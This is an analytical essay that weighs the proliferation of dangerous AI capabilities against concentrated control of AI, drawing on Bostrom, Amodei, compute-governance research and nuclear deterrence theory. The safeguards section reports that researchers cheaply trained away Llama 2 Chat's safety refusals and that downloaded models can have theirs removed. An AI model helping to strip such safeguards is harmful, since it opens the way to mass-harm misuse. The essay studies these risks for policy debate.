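# Is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities a greater threat than concentrated control of AI?

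## The claim and the terms it uses

Many proposed AI safety rules limit who may build or use the most capable systems. Critics say such limits concentrate power, because a few companies and officials keep the technology and everyone else needs their permission. A common reply is that letting dangerous capabilities spread freely is worse, because they would also reach terrorists, criminals and rogue states, and one such actor might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Both dangers can exist at once. The dispute is over which is more likely, which would do more damage or be harder to undo, and how much a rule against one increases the other.

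The charge has a political form and a commercial one. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warned that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power to an unsustainable degree. The Decoder reported on critics who accuse the AI company Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The bluntest reply is a forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, by a writer named Felix who works on limiting the spread of offensive AI. Felix argues that where a technology allows cheap weapons and no workable defence, the only realistic control is to stop it spreading. That requires a central authority with an advantage over everyone else, and the resulting concentration of power seems to Felix "both necessary and… probably ok?" Felix wrote the post in a morning to stress-test an idea, and most advocates of restriction are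 more guarded about whether such concentration would be acceptable.

### Models, safeguards and routes of spread

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor those requests and cut users off. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable at a given date.

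Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent harmful results, including refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. Most of these run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a model whose weights someone has downloaded. The refusals remain in the downloaded model, but users can train them away. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had published, with $200 and a single graphics processor. The altered model answered the vast majority of requests for harmful information. Closed models also have weaknesses, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that attackers find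 weaknesses much more easily in open systems, and that developers can't fix newly discovered ones in copies already released.

Developers can also choose tiered access, which falls between publication and secrecy. They give sensitive capabilities only to vetted users and offer everyone else a restricted version.

Proliferation means the spread of a capability to more actors, and publishing weights is only one way it happens. Thieves can steal a closed model's weights, or an insider can leak them. A rival can copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. A closed model with weak safeguards gives the capability to anyone with an account, even though the weights stay private. Training also gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues note that a given level of performance takes fewer computing operations each year and that each dollar buys more operations, so others can eventually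 afford an ability that only a handful of firms once could, even if nobody leaks anything. The capability lag is the time between a capability's appearance in the best closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

Control of AI is concentrated when a few companies, officials or governments decide who may build or use the most capable systems. This can happen even when model weights are open. Bengio expects training the most advanced systems to be so expensive that very few organisations can do it, which would give them "immense power" whether or not they publish their models. Some of the concentration that critics attribute to safety rules would therefore exist without those rules, and publishing a model would let more people use it without enabling them to build the next one.

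### Misuse from below and from above

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could materially help someone cause mass harm, mainly in biology, chemistry or cyberattack. Some definitions also include AI systems acting against all their users, which is a separate problem from what people do with AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses one of these broader definitions.

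The people who might do harm with such a capability fall into two groups. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) was early to describe both in a single chapter. It distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse, in which individuals or small groups use AI to cause a disaster, from "top-down" misuse, in which governments or corporations use AI to entrench their own position.

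On their account, misuse from below is a risk when many people hold a powerful technology, because it takes only one of them to do great damage, even without malice. They imagine several research teams, each deciding whether to publish an AI system with biological skills. If just one team thinks the benefits are worth the risk, the system gets published, even though most of the teams judged it too risky.

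Hendrycks and colleagues treat misuse from above as a possible consequence of preventing misuse from below. A government frightened of bioterrorism might adopt intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which they warn could easily become an overcorrection. Past dictatorships needed millions of willing functionaries and were vulnerable when the dictator died. A regime with capable AI might need far fewer people and might survive its leader's death. They conclude that society must strike a balance in who gets access to AI and how much governments may watch. Their ideal is a world in which extremely dangerous systems either do not exist or belong to a democratically accountable body, though this does not specify how to get there.

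The distinction was still in use in January 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate concerns about AI, according to Gizmodo. The two categories can overlap, because a rogue state rules its own subjects but is a small, reckless actor to the great powers. "Concentration" also covers outcomes of very different severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines power centralization in terms of unequal wealth and an unfair share of the benefits, which is much less severe than a permanent dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly asks anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration to explain how influence turns into harm and why the usual means of correction fail. Predictions of catastrophe from proliferation need a similar explanation, because the fact that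 many people hold a capability does not by itself establish that disaster will follow.

### The argument as six premises

Set out in steps, the case for restriction runs as follows.

1. Some AI capabilities allow a person or a small group to cause mass harm.
2. If many people hold such a capability, some of them will use it that way.
3. Threats of retaliation or punishment do not stop those people.
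4. Restriction can keep the capability from them.
5. Laws and institutions can keep in check the power that restriction gives to the few.
6. So the expected harm with restriction is lower than the expected harm without it.

This is a reconstruction, and different advocates lean on different steps.

Controlled tests bear most directly on premise 1. They measure uplift, which is how much more successful a person is with AI than with other tools, and without uplift there is nothing to restrict. But the premise also depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending when both sides have the technology. Some defenders of open release argue that if everyone has powerful AI, the good users will outnumber and defeat the bad. Bengio answers that an attacker can choose the weapon that most favours attack. Someone can prepare a pathogen in secret and release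 it all at once, and the defenders then have to find a cure while it spreads. Felix adds that a single cheap weapon of this kind would be enough to defeat the plan of distributing AI for defence. Both replies depend on the factual claim that AI puts at least one such weapon within reach, which neither writer establishes by argument.

Premise 2 rests on the history of violence by non-state actors (people or groups that do not act for a government) and on recorded misuse of AI systems already in use. This misuse is evidence of intent, but weaker evidence of how much harm could follow. If no one has yet caused mass deaths with an AI model, the reason may be that few people want to, or that the models so far have not been good enough.

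The evidence on premise 3 is mostly theoretical. Deterrence means preventing an act by credibly threatening retaliation or punishment, and it requires attribution, the ability to establish who carried out an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore recommends deterrence between major powers and nonproliferation against rogue actors. A rogue state fits the premise less well than a terrorist cell does, because it has territory and leaders that others can threaten.

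The evidence on premise 4, that restriction works at all, comes from measurements of the capability lag and case studies of earlier attempts to restrict law-abiding users in order to stop a few dangerous ones. If a restricted ability appears in a free download after a few months, restriction has delayed access by that long.

Premise 5 is the most sharply disputed, and the relevant evidence is the historical record of states and the documented abuse of control over AI. Felix supports it by arguing that if AI makes goods and labour very cheap, a few rulers with even a mild preference for other people's welfare could afford to keep everyone comfortable. A commenter on the post replies that people also have an urge to dominate others, which in many is stronger than altruism, and that comfort without power does not last. The commenter has the stronger argument, because a guarantee that depends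 on the goodwill of rulers is not a check on them. A similar forum post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, calls concentration perhaps the "least-bad practical option" but still puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1 to 10 per cent. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) That estimate is one writer's guess, but it is not small, and the writer is sympathetic to concentration.

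The conclusion, premise 6, compares the expected harm of the two threats. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, the same as an abuse of power that is certain to kill 1,000 people annually. Premise 6 does not follow from premises 1 to 5 by logic alone, because those premises are only about what can happen or sometimes will. Someone could accept all five and still think that the checks on power would fail often enough, and badly enough, to make concentrated control the greater threat. All the evidence bears on this comparison, including surveys in which experts in effect report their own overall estimates.

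### A risk, the greater risk, and a reason to restrict

People who argue about this question often conflate three claims: that proliferation is a risk, that it is a greater risk than concentrated control, and that governments should therefore restrict access. For example, in its passage on proliferation, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns of artificial pandemics or major cyberattacks by "rogue or incautious actors" and concludes that limits are needed, without comparing this danger to that of concentrated control. The paper lists how to keep the benefits of widespread access as an open research question.

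One can accept that proliferation is dangerous but deny that it is a greater threat than concentrated control. The commenter on Felix's post agrees that small groups may become able to hurt powerful states, though not to defeat them, and welcomes this. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant shoot a knight, and that they will keep it only while they can threaten the powerful. This may be right about firearms, which a crowd can aim at a ruler, but it applies poorly to an engineered pathogen, which would kill the crowd as well.

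Accepting the ranking does not settle the policy either. Restriction might fail, or a less burdensome measure might work as well. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues recommends wastewater monitoring for early detection of pathogens and better protective equipment, neither of which restricts access to AI. And a person who fears governments more than terrorists could still favour a particular restriction if it prevented a good deal of misuse and added little to anyone's power. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release. He would confine that power to four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and protect it against political favouritism. In the same essay he warns that AI could become "the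 ultimate tool of autocracy". These positions are consistent because each rule has to be judged by how much misuse from below it prevents and how much opportunity for misuse from above it creates, and a testing requirement can differ from a government monopoly in both respects. The same test applies to each rule proposed in the continuing dispute in 2026 over open-weight models.

### What the compute-governance paper concedes

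Advocates of restriction have acknowledged the danger of concentration, most clearly in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its nineteen authors include Bengio and several researchers then at OpenAI, and its subject is compute, the computing power used to train AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, a few companies control key steps in making them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Governments can therefore see who has large amounts of compute and deny it to some. Sastry and colleagues explore measures such as an international registry of AI chips, hardware that an authority can disable remotely, and arrangements that require several parties to consent before a risky training run goes ahead.

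The paper calls compute governance "a double-edged sword" and, citing Howard, lists centralization and concentration of power among its risks. Some risks are technical. An attacker might seize a remote kill switch or steal a central record of who is computing what. There are also political risks. Companies may capture the regulator and use it for their own ends, and centralized power has in the past suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and made bad economic decisions. These examples don't establish how large the danger is, but they do show that the critics' charge has a basis.

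The paper proposes guardrails that develop premise 5 in detail. Regulators would leave consumer hardware alone, which would exempt nearly everyone. By the paper's estimate, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold in American rules of the time, would have cost at least $100 million in rented computing. Regulators would use advance controls only against harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and would review their thresholds at least once a year. Courts, inspectors general and whistle-blower protections would constrain the regulators. These designs are reasonable, but a list of safeguards cannot show that they would hold against a government that wanted to remove them.

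Falling costs also bring the guardrails into conflict with premise 4. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. If regulators leave small-scale computing alone, as promised, a growing number of risky capabilities will escape them, as the authors accept. Regulating those capabilities on ordinary machines would mean giving up the guardrail that protected ordinary users. The authors propose that society use the powerful systems it can still govern to build defences before the same abilities become cheap. On that view, restriction provides time to prepare, and its value depends on how long the capability lag lasts and what defenders do with it.

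## Theory: why access for many actors could end in catastrophe

The first two premises are that some capabilities let a small group cause mass harm and that some people who have them would use them. The best-known argument for both comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which predates today's AI systems. Bostrom considers what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction. He writes about technology in general, and his main examples are nuclear and biological weapons.

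### An easy way to build a nuclear bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes nuclear bombs possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a different history, in which Szilard finds that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a bomb.

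Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to explain the danger, and each explanation would spread the secret further. Even if the American government believed him and closed every physics department, students forced out of their field would wonder why, a few would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. After the first explosions, governments might confiscate the materials but could never collect every shard of glass. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic one, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

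In reality only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no non-state actor has ever had one. Bostrom partly credits treaties for this but adds that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has limited capacity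 for global governance, so nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people mainly want money, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks civilisation could still survive if it is true, because much stronger policing and global governance could in principle end the default condition.

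The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two weapons, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years, because one successful attempt anywhere would be enough to destroy it.

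The paper also covers dangers from powerful actors. A technology that rewarded whichever state struck first could devastate the world even if only two states had it. Motives found in one actor in a million would hardly matter, because the incentive to strike first would move ordinary leaders. Limiting a technology to a few actors therefore protects against rare motives but not against incentives like this.

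### Why fewer would-be destroyers might barely help

One response would be to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. He estimates that halving this group would cut the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reason is that nobody knows in advance how many attackers a catastrophe would require. A new weapon might let one user kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each step on that scale as roughly equally likely.

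Suppose the residual is one in a million of the world's population, or about 8,000 people, though Bostrom finds a higher share plausible. Halving it would still leave 4,000 willing people, far more than enough if a catastrophe takes one attacker or a hundred. Halving prevents a catastrophe only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is about 8 per cent of the range from one to 8,000.

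This estimate assumes that practically everyone can use the weapon. Bostrom notes that a new technique might at first require specialised equipment and training, so only people in certain laboratories could use it. Screening those people more closely could then make a real difference for a few years. The effect of a precaution therefore depends on how many people have access to the weapon, as well as on how many malicious people there are in the world.

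### The chance of at least one attack

Suppose N people hold a dangerous capability, each has the same probability p of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, and they act independently. The chance that one particular holder does not attack successfully is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one successful attack in the year is therefore

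1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Let p, the chance that any one holder attacks in a given year, be one in a million. The chance of at least one attack a year is then about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 holders and about 63 per cent with a million. A million holders would average one attack a year, but some years would have several and others none. Each holder is equally likely to attack in both groups, so the difference in risk comes only from the number of holders, N. While N × p stays well below one, ten times as many holders means about ten times the risk.

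To cover several years, one multiplies the exponent by the number of years. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used this version to estimate how long a technical civilisation can last once many of its members are able to end it. He found that the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by N × p. As a stand-in for N, he used the roughly 180,000 author names that appeared on five or more papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, since these people might be able to exploit some future genetic technique. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the one-in-a-million rate to that number and gets a median of 3.8 years. If an attack also needed a great deal of capital, so that only 2,755 entities could mount one, the median would be 251 years, but the accumulated risk would still reach 5 per cent in under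 19 years. These times are shorter if the number of holders grows. Sotos calculates that growth of 1 per cent a year reduces a median of 600 years to about 190.

These calculations illustrate a mechanism but are poor forecasts. Someone who has published five papers on genetics can't necessarily make a plague that ends civilisation, and the one-in-a-million rate is an assumption. If all 180,000 people had been able to make one since 2015, the same formula would have given civilisation about a one-in-seven chance of reaching 2026. Civilisation more likely survived because almost none of them had the ability, or because the true rate is far lower.

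### The chance of trying and the chance of succeeding

The number p is the chance that a holder attempts an attack in a given year, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If one holder in 100,000 tries each year and one attempt in ten succeeds, p is one in a million. The table gives the yearly chance of at least one successful attack under different assumptions.

| Chance that a holder tries in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk with 1,000 holders | Risk with 1 million holders |
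|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The formula uses only the product of the two chances, so a tenfold fall in either has the same effect. With few holders, the risk is proportional to each chance. With a million holders and a high rate of success, an attack is nearly certain, and moderate reductions in either chance change little. In the last row, however, a million holders pose no more risk than 1,000 do in the second row. A warning that millions of people will soon have some capability is therefore incomplete without estimates of how many would try and how often they would succeed, and nobody knows either figure well.

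### Ability and motive in the same person

The table gives every holder the same chances. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the world has been protected so far because the people most able to cause mass death seldom want to. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers at random usually lacks the skill and patience. Amodei acknowledges exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. But neither Ivins nor the other skilled attackers Amodei names used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they couldn't make or obtain one.

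Amodei fears that AI could remove this protection. A capable model could guide a person of average ability through weeks or months of work and help when a step went wrong. A disturbed loner would then have a virologist's ability without the temperament and career that usually come with it.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that each of 10,000 experts has a one-in-ten-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Another 100 million unskilled people are each ten times as likely to try but have no chance of success. The risk of a successful attack is then about 0.01 per cent a year. If AI gives the unskilled group a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, the risk rises to nearly 10 per cent a year, because about 100 of them try each year.

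Most of that increase comes from more people gaining some ability, rather than from the broken link between ability and motive that Amodei emphasises. If ability stayed as rare as before but no longer went with a peaceful temperament, the risk in this example would rise only tenfold, to 0.1 per cent.

Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's claim. He replies that when an attack requires skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, however skill and motive are related in the wider population. He predicts that if attacks took less skill, many less able people would attempt them, as they already do with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings. The reply is sound, but it implies that the record of successful attacks can neither refute nor confirm his claim.

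Amodei thinks a better objection is that people able to carry out a biological attack might still not want to. The attack could infect the attacker, and it would be hard to target particular people. It doesn't resemble the military-style fantasies that attract many violent people, and most disturbed people would lack the patience for months of preparation. The kinds of murder people commit also change over time. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings later became more common, though no technological change explains the shift.

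He thinks this is weak protection. Fashions change, ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 have shown great patience, and advances in biology may add a motive by making it possible to target people of a particular ancestry. He doubts that an attack would come as soon as one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk if millions of people could carry one out over a few years. His argument follows the many-actors calculation but does not estimate how often people would try. In the table, raising that figure tenfold raises the risk from below 10 per cent to 63 per cent.

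Amodei expects destruction to come from small actors because they are so numerous, and seizures of power to come from the actors that are already strongest. He does not present the argument as a ranking of the two threats, but he writes that people should worry about seizures of power "likely substantially more so" than about destruction.

### Holders who influence one another

The formula assumes that holders act independently, but they copy each other, learn from the same sources and work in groups. In the extreme case, a million holders would either all attack together or all refrain. With p still at one in a million, the yearly chance of any attack would then be one in a million instead of 63 per cent. Real people are nowhere near that coordinated, but any tendency to act together means that, for the same average number of attacks, more years pass without one and the bad years have more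 of them.

Bunching makes the formula too pessimistic for a pathogen that needs only one release. But with weapons that each destroy one city, it makes it more likely that hundreds of attackers strike close together. Bostrom expects something like this, because one such attack would show everyone that it was possible.

Uncertainty about p also lowers the estimate. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million, which keeps its average at one in a million. The risk from a million holders is then about 10 per cent in the first case and 85 per cent in the second, which averages to about 47 per cent.

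Differences among the holders can also raise the risk. Sotos points to the person who acquires a technique in order to use it. That person's p is close to 1, so they alone pose more risk than a million ordinary holders with a p of one in a million each. This matters for open release because nobody screens the people who download a model, and those with the worst intentions have an unusually strong reason to look for one.

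### Defenders with the same technology

If access spreads, defenders gain it too. In Sotos's model, better defences reduce N, because people no longer have the means to end civilisation if defenders can stop their weapons. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes once protection becomes effective and reasonably affordable, and he recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

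But defence has to keep pace with the number of attackers. A defence that stops 99 of every 100 otherwise successful attacks offsets at most a hundredfold increase in actors with access. Amodei shares Bengio's worry that defenders would have to respond to a pathogen that was already spreading. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, because they are much less likely to kill people and investment might let defenders keep up with attackers or overtake them.

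Sotos also reports a more abstract argument that defence must fail. A theorem in computer science states that no program can stop every possible piece of invasive self-replicating software, so, the argument goes, no medical treatment could stop every engineered organism. Sotos is unsure that the theorem strictly applies. Even if it does, it rules out only a perfect defence, and a defence that stopped most attacks would still greatly lower the risk. Masks and clean indoor air can block even an agent that no laboratory has identified.

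In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls simple, immensely destructive methods that governments could hardly control "recipes for ruin". He at first thought that the laws of physics and the existing level of technology decided whether such recipes exist. He now thinks it also depends on circumstances, such as whether people's immune systems can already fight a given pathogen. This is a reason for hope, because defenders have some power to change such circumstances.

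### Hanson's doubt about the trend

Many people who take Bostrom's argument seriously believe that destruction is already becoming easier for small groups. The economist Robin Hanson questions this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post on an early version of Bostrom's paper. He wrote that he had heard the claim made about guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes, but had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

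Hanson cites two writers in support. Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were only as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

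This is a good objection to the claim that history already shows the trend, but it is weaker against Amodei's claim that scarce skill has held small attackers back until now. If he is right, the record should look much as Sandberg describes it, and a change would appear only once AI supplied the skill. Cost may also be a poor guide, because thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build, as a commenter on Hanson's post observes. This applies strongly to AI models, which may be very expensive to train but cost almost nothing to copy.

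Nielsen gives a further reason not to rely on past safety. A simple arrangement of ordinary materials could be catastrophic even if it has never come about by chance, because chance tries only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. A designer who understands the materials can search for the dangerous ones. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire until their chemists learned to make oxygen and a strong spark, after which one person could set the sands burning across the surface. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it, but it is no evidence that the Earth is such a world, and Nielsen treats that question as open. He calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation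 nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as limited as they are.

Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, citing the legal principle that "bad cases make bad law". An unlikely catastrophe that calls for more government has to be weighed against unlikely catastrophes that more government might cause, and he thinks that may be very hard. The difficulty is real, but it applies equally to both sides, so anyone who ignored an engineered plague because of it would also have to ignore a permanent dictatorship.

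In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a nearly random draw from an urn. He proposes that researchers reduce the uncertainty by mapping the possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that societies can foresee and avoid the dangerous ones. Such a map might help to test Bostrom's hypothesis, but it could also guide attackers. Nielsen observes that knowing what to look for can be almost enough to create a dangerous technology.

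### Who the apocalyptic residual are

Bostrom says little about the people in the apocalyptic residual beyond listing motives such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion and delusion. Ćirković objects to treating them as a fixed group. Because people join and leave it, he thinks it is more useful to ask what makes someone willing to destroy civilisation. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who become willing. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After seeing Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth.

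A novel is weak evidence, and another character in the same book becomes radical through environmentalism in a free country. Ćirković also cites scholarship on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but he doesn't measure how many would-be mass killers totalitarian regimes produce. Bostrom's calculation suggests that a smaller residual would help little once a weapon is easy enough for anyone to use. Ćirković replies that even easy methods probably require some minimum number of people to work together, and that a smaller pool of recruits would at least delay a catastrophe.

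His argument matters most for the comparison with concentrated control because it implies that one danger can worsen the other. He describes a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to stop a few destructive people, which leads to creeping totalitarianism, and the repression radicalises more people. In the formula, the same measures would lower the chance that an attempt succeeds but raise the chance that someone tries. The risk of an attack would fall only if the first effect outweighed the second.

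## Theory: which actors can be deterred

The third premise is that threats of retaliation or punishment do not stop the people who would use a dangerous capability for mass harm. If threats stop some of them, fewer will try to attack, and the capability's spread is less dangerous. Most of the theory comes from the study of nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) distinguishes defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, from deterrence, which threatens a punishment that outweighs the attacker's gain, even if the deterrer could not stop the attack.

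### What deterrence requires

Deterrence has four main conditions. The victim must be able to find out who attacked. The attacker must value something that the victim can destroy or take away. The threat to do so must be credible, which means the victim needs the means and the will to carry it out. And the attacker must weigh what it could lose against what it could gain, at least roughly. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute that favours halting the development of advanced AI, has a longer checklist, which adds that the deterrer must draw a clear line and be able to see when someone crosses it. The line is obvious for an attack that kills thousands of people, but much less so when one state wants to deter another from building something.

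The conditions fit together in a simple calculation. Suppose an attacker would gain G from an attack and lose L if punished. The attacker thinks the victim will identify them with probability a and, having done so, will punish them with probability r. The attack is worthwhile only if

G > a × r × L

If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, even a 1 per cent chance of punishment is more than enough to deter an attacker. If the loss would be only twice the gain, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A severe punishment can therefore make up for doubtful attribution. But better attribution can't deter an attacker with nothing to lose, such as one who does not mind dying, because even certain punishment would make no difference.

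### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Waltz argues that nuclear weapons make the loss L so large that leaders hardly need to calculate. Before a conventional war, each side could hope to win or at least limit its losses, and leaders often misjudged their chances. With nuclear weapons, they need only ask whether they would lose two cities or ten. Small arsenals can have this effect too, because no attacker could be sure of destroying every weapon. Waltz suggests that a minor power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others suspect it has more. He concludes that new nuclear states would become more cautious, as the old ones did.

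The political scientist Scott Sagan disputes this. His book with Waltz, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, continues their debate and restates the two positions as "more may be better" and "more will be worse". Sagan argues mainly that new nuclear states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons. A threat of retaliation influences what leaders decide, but it can't prevent an accident or a launch they never ordered. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post on the debate, calls it an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is true if one failure would be intolerable, but Waltz thinks a nuclear strike by a weak state, though terrible, would not end the world or draw in the great powers.

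Even if Waltz is right about states, his argument gives little support for spreading dangerous AI capabilities widely. He was considering perhaps ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states, and he was glad that the number was growing slowly, having by his count reached seven in 35 years. Each new nuclear state would have a government with cities and a population to protect. The millions of people who can download a model are not all in a comparable position, and the risk of accidents that worried Sagan grows with every careless holder.

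### Attribution and proxies

Waltz argues that a state's leaders could never be sure of staying unidentified if they fired a nuclear weapon anonymously, and that none would take the risk even if they thought retaliation unlikely. But a state might instead give the weapon to terrorists and let them use it.

The fear that a state might give nuclear weapons to terrorists was a core justification for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) accept that this fear is logical, since a state that could arrange an anonymous attack could destroy an enemy and escape punishment. To test whether such attacks could stay anonymous, they examined a decade of terrorist attacks. Investigators traced 73 per cent of high-casualty attacks to those responsible, according to the Belfer Center's policy brief on the research, *States Will Not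 Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. Lieber and Press put the figure at 97 per cent for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major allied country.

They argue that once a terrorist group had been identified, its state sponsor would be easy to identify too. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and Pakistan is the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would be as reluctant to give terrorists a nuclear weapon as to use one directly.

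The victim might also retaliate without waiting for proof. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* repeats an example from Lieber and Press's article, in which Hezbollah bombs Israel and Israel suspects that Iran supplied the weapons. Lieber and Press find it hard to imagine that Israel's leaders would hold back because of lingering doubts. This willingness to act on suspicion strengthens deterrence, but it also means that a victim might punish the wrong country. Waltz sees that danger as another reason for caution, because a nuclear-armed Libya could be punished for somebody else's anonymous attack. But the same danger could tempt a third party to stage an attack and let Libya take the blame.

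Terrorists might also obtain a weapon without a government's consent, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) argues in reply to Lieber and Press. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* therefore looks at how to make states guard their weapons better as well as how to stop them giving weapons away. Both aims depend on scientists being able to trace nuclear material to its source. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) contains a harsher proposal, a "negligence doctrine" under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose material the terrorists had used. A threat to attack a country for poor security would be hard to believe. But the idea of deterring the supplier when nobody can deter the user could apply to AI in a milder form, such as fines for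 developers that fail to protect their models.

Lieber and Press's findings carry over poorly to AI because nuclear weapons have very few possible suppliers and scientists can identify the origin of nuclear material. A pathogen made with a model's advice may carry no trace of the model, and doctors might at first mistake the outbreak for a natural one. Cyberattackers can work through other people's computers, and a government can hire or tolerate criminals and then deny involvement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that attacks carried out with AI may be harder to trace.

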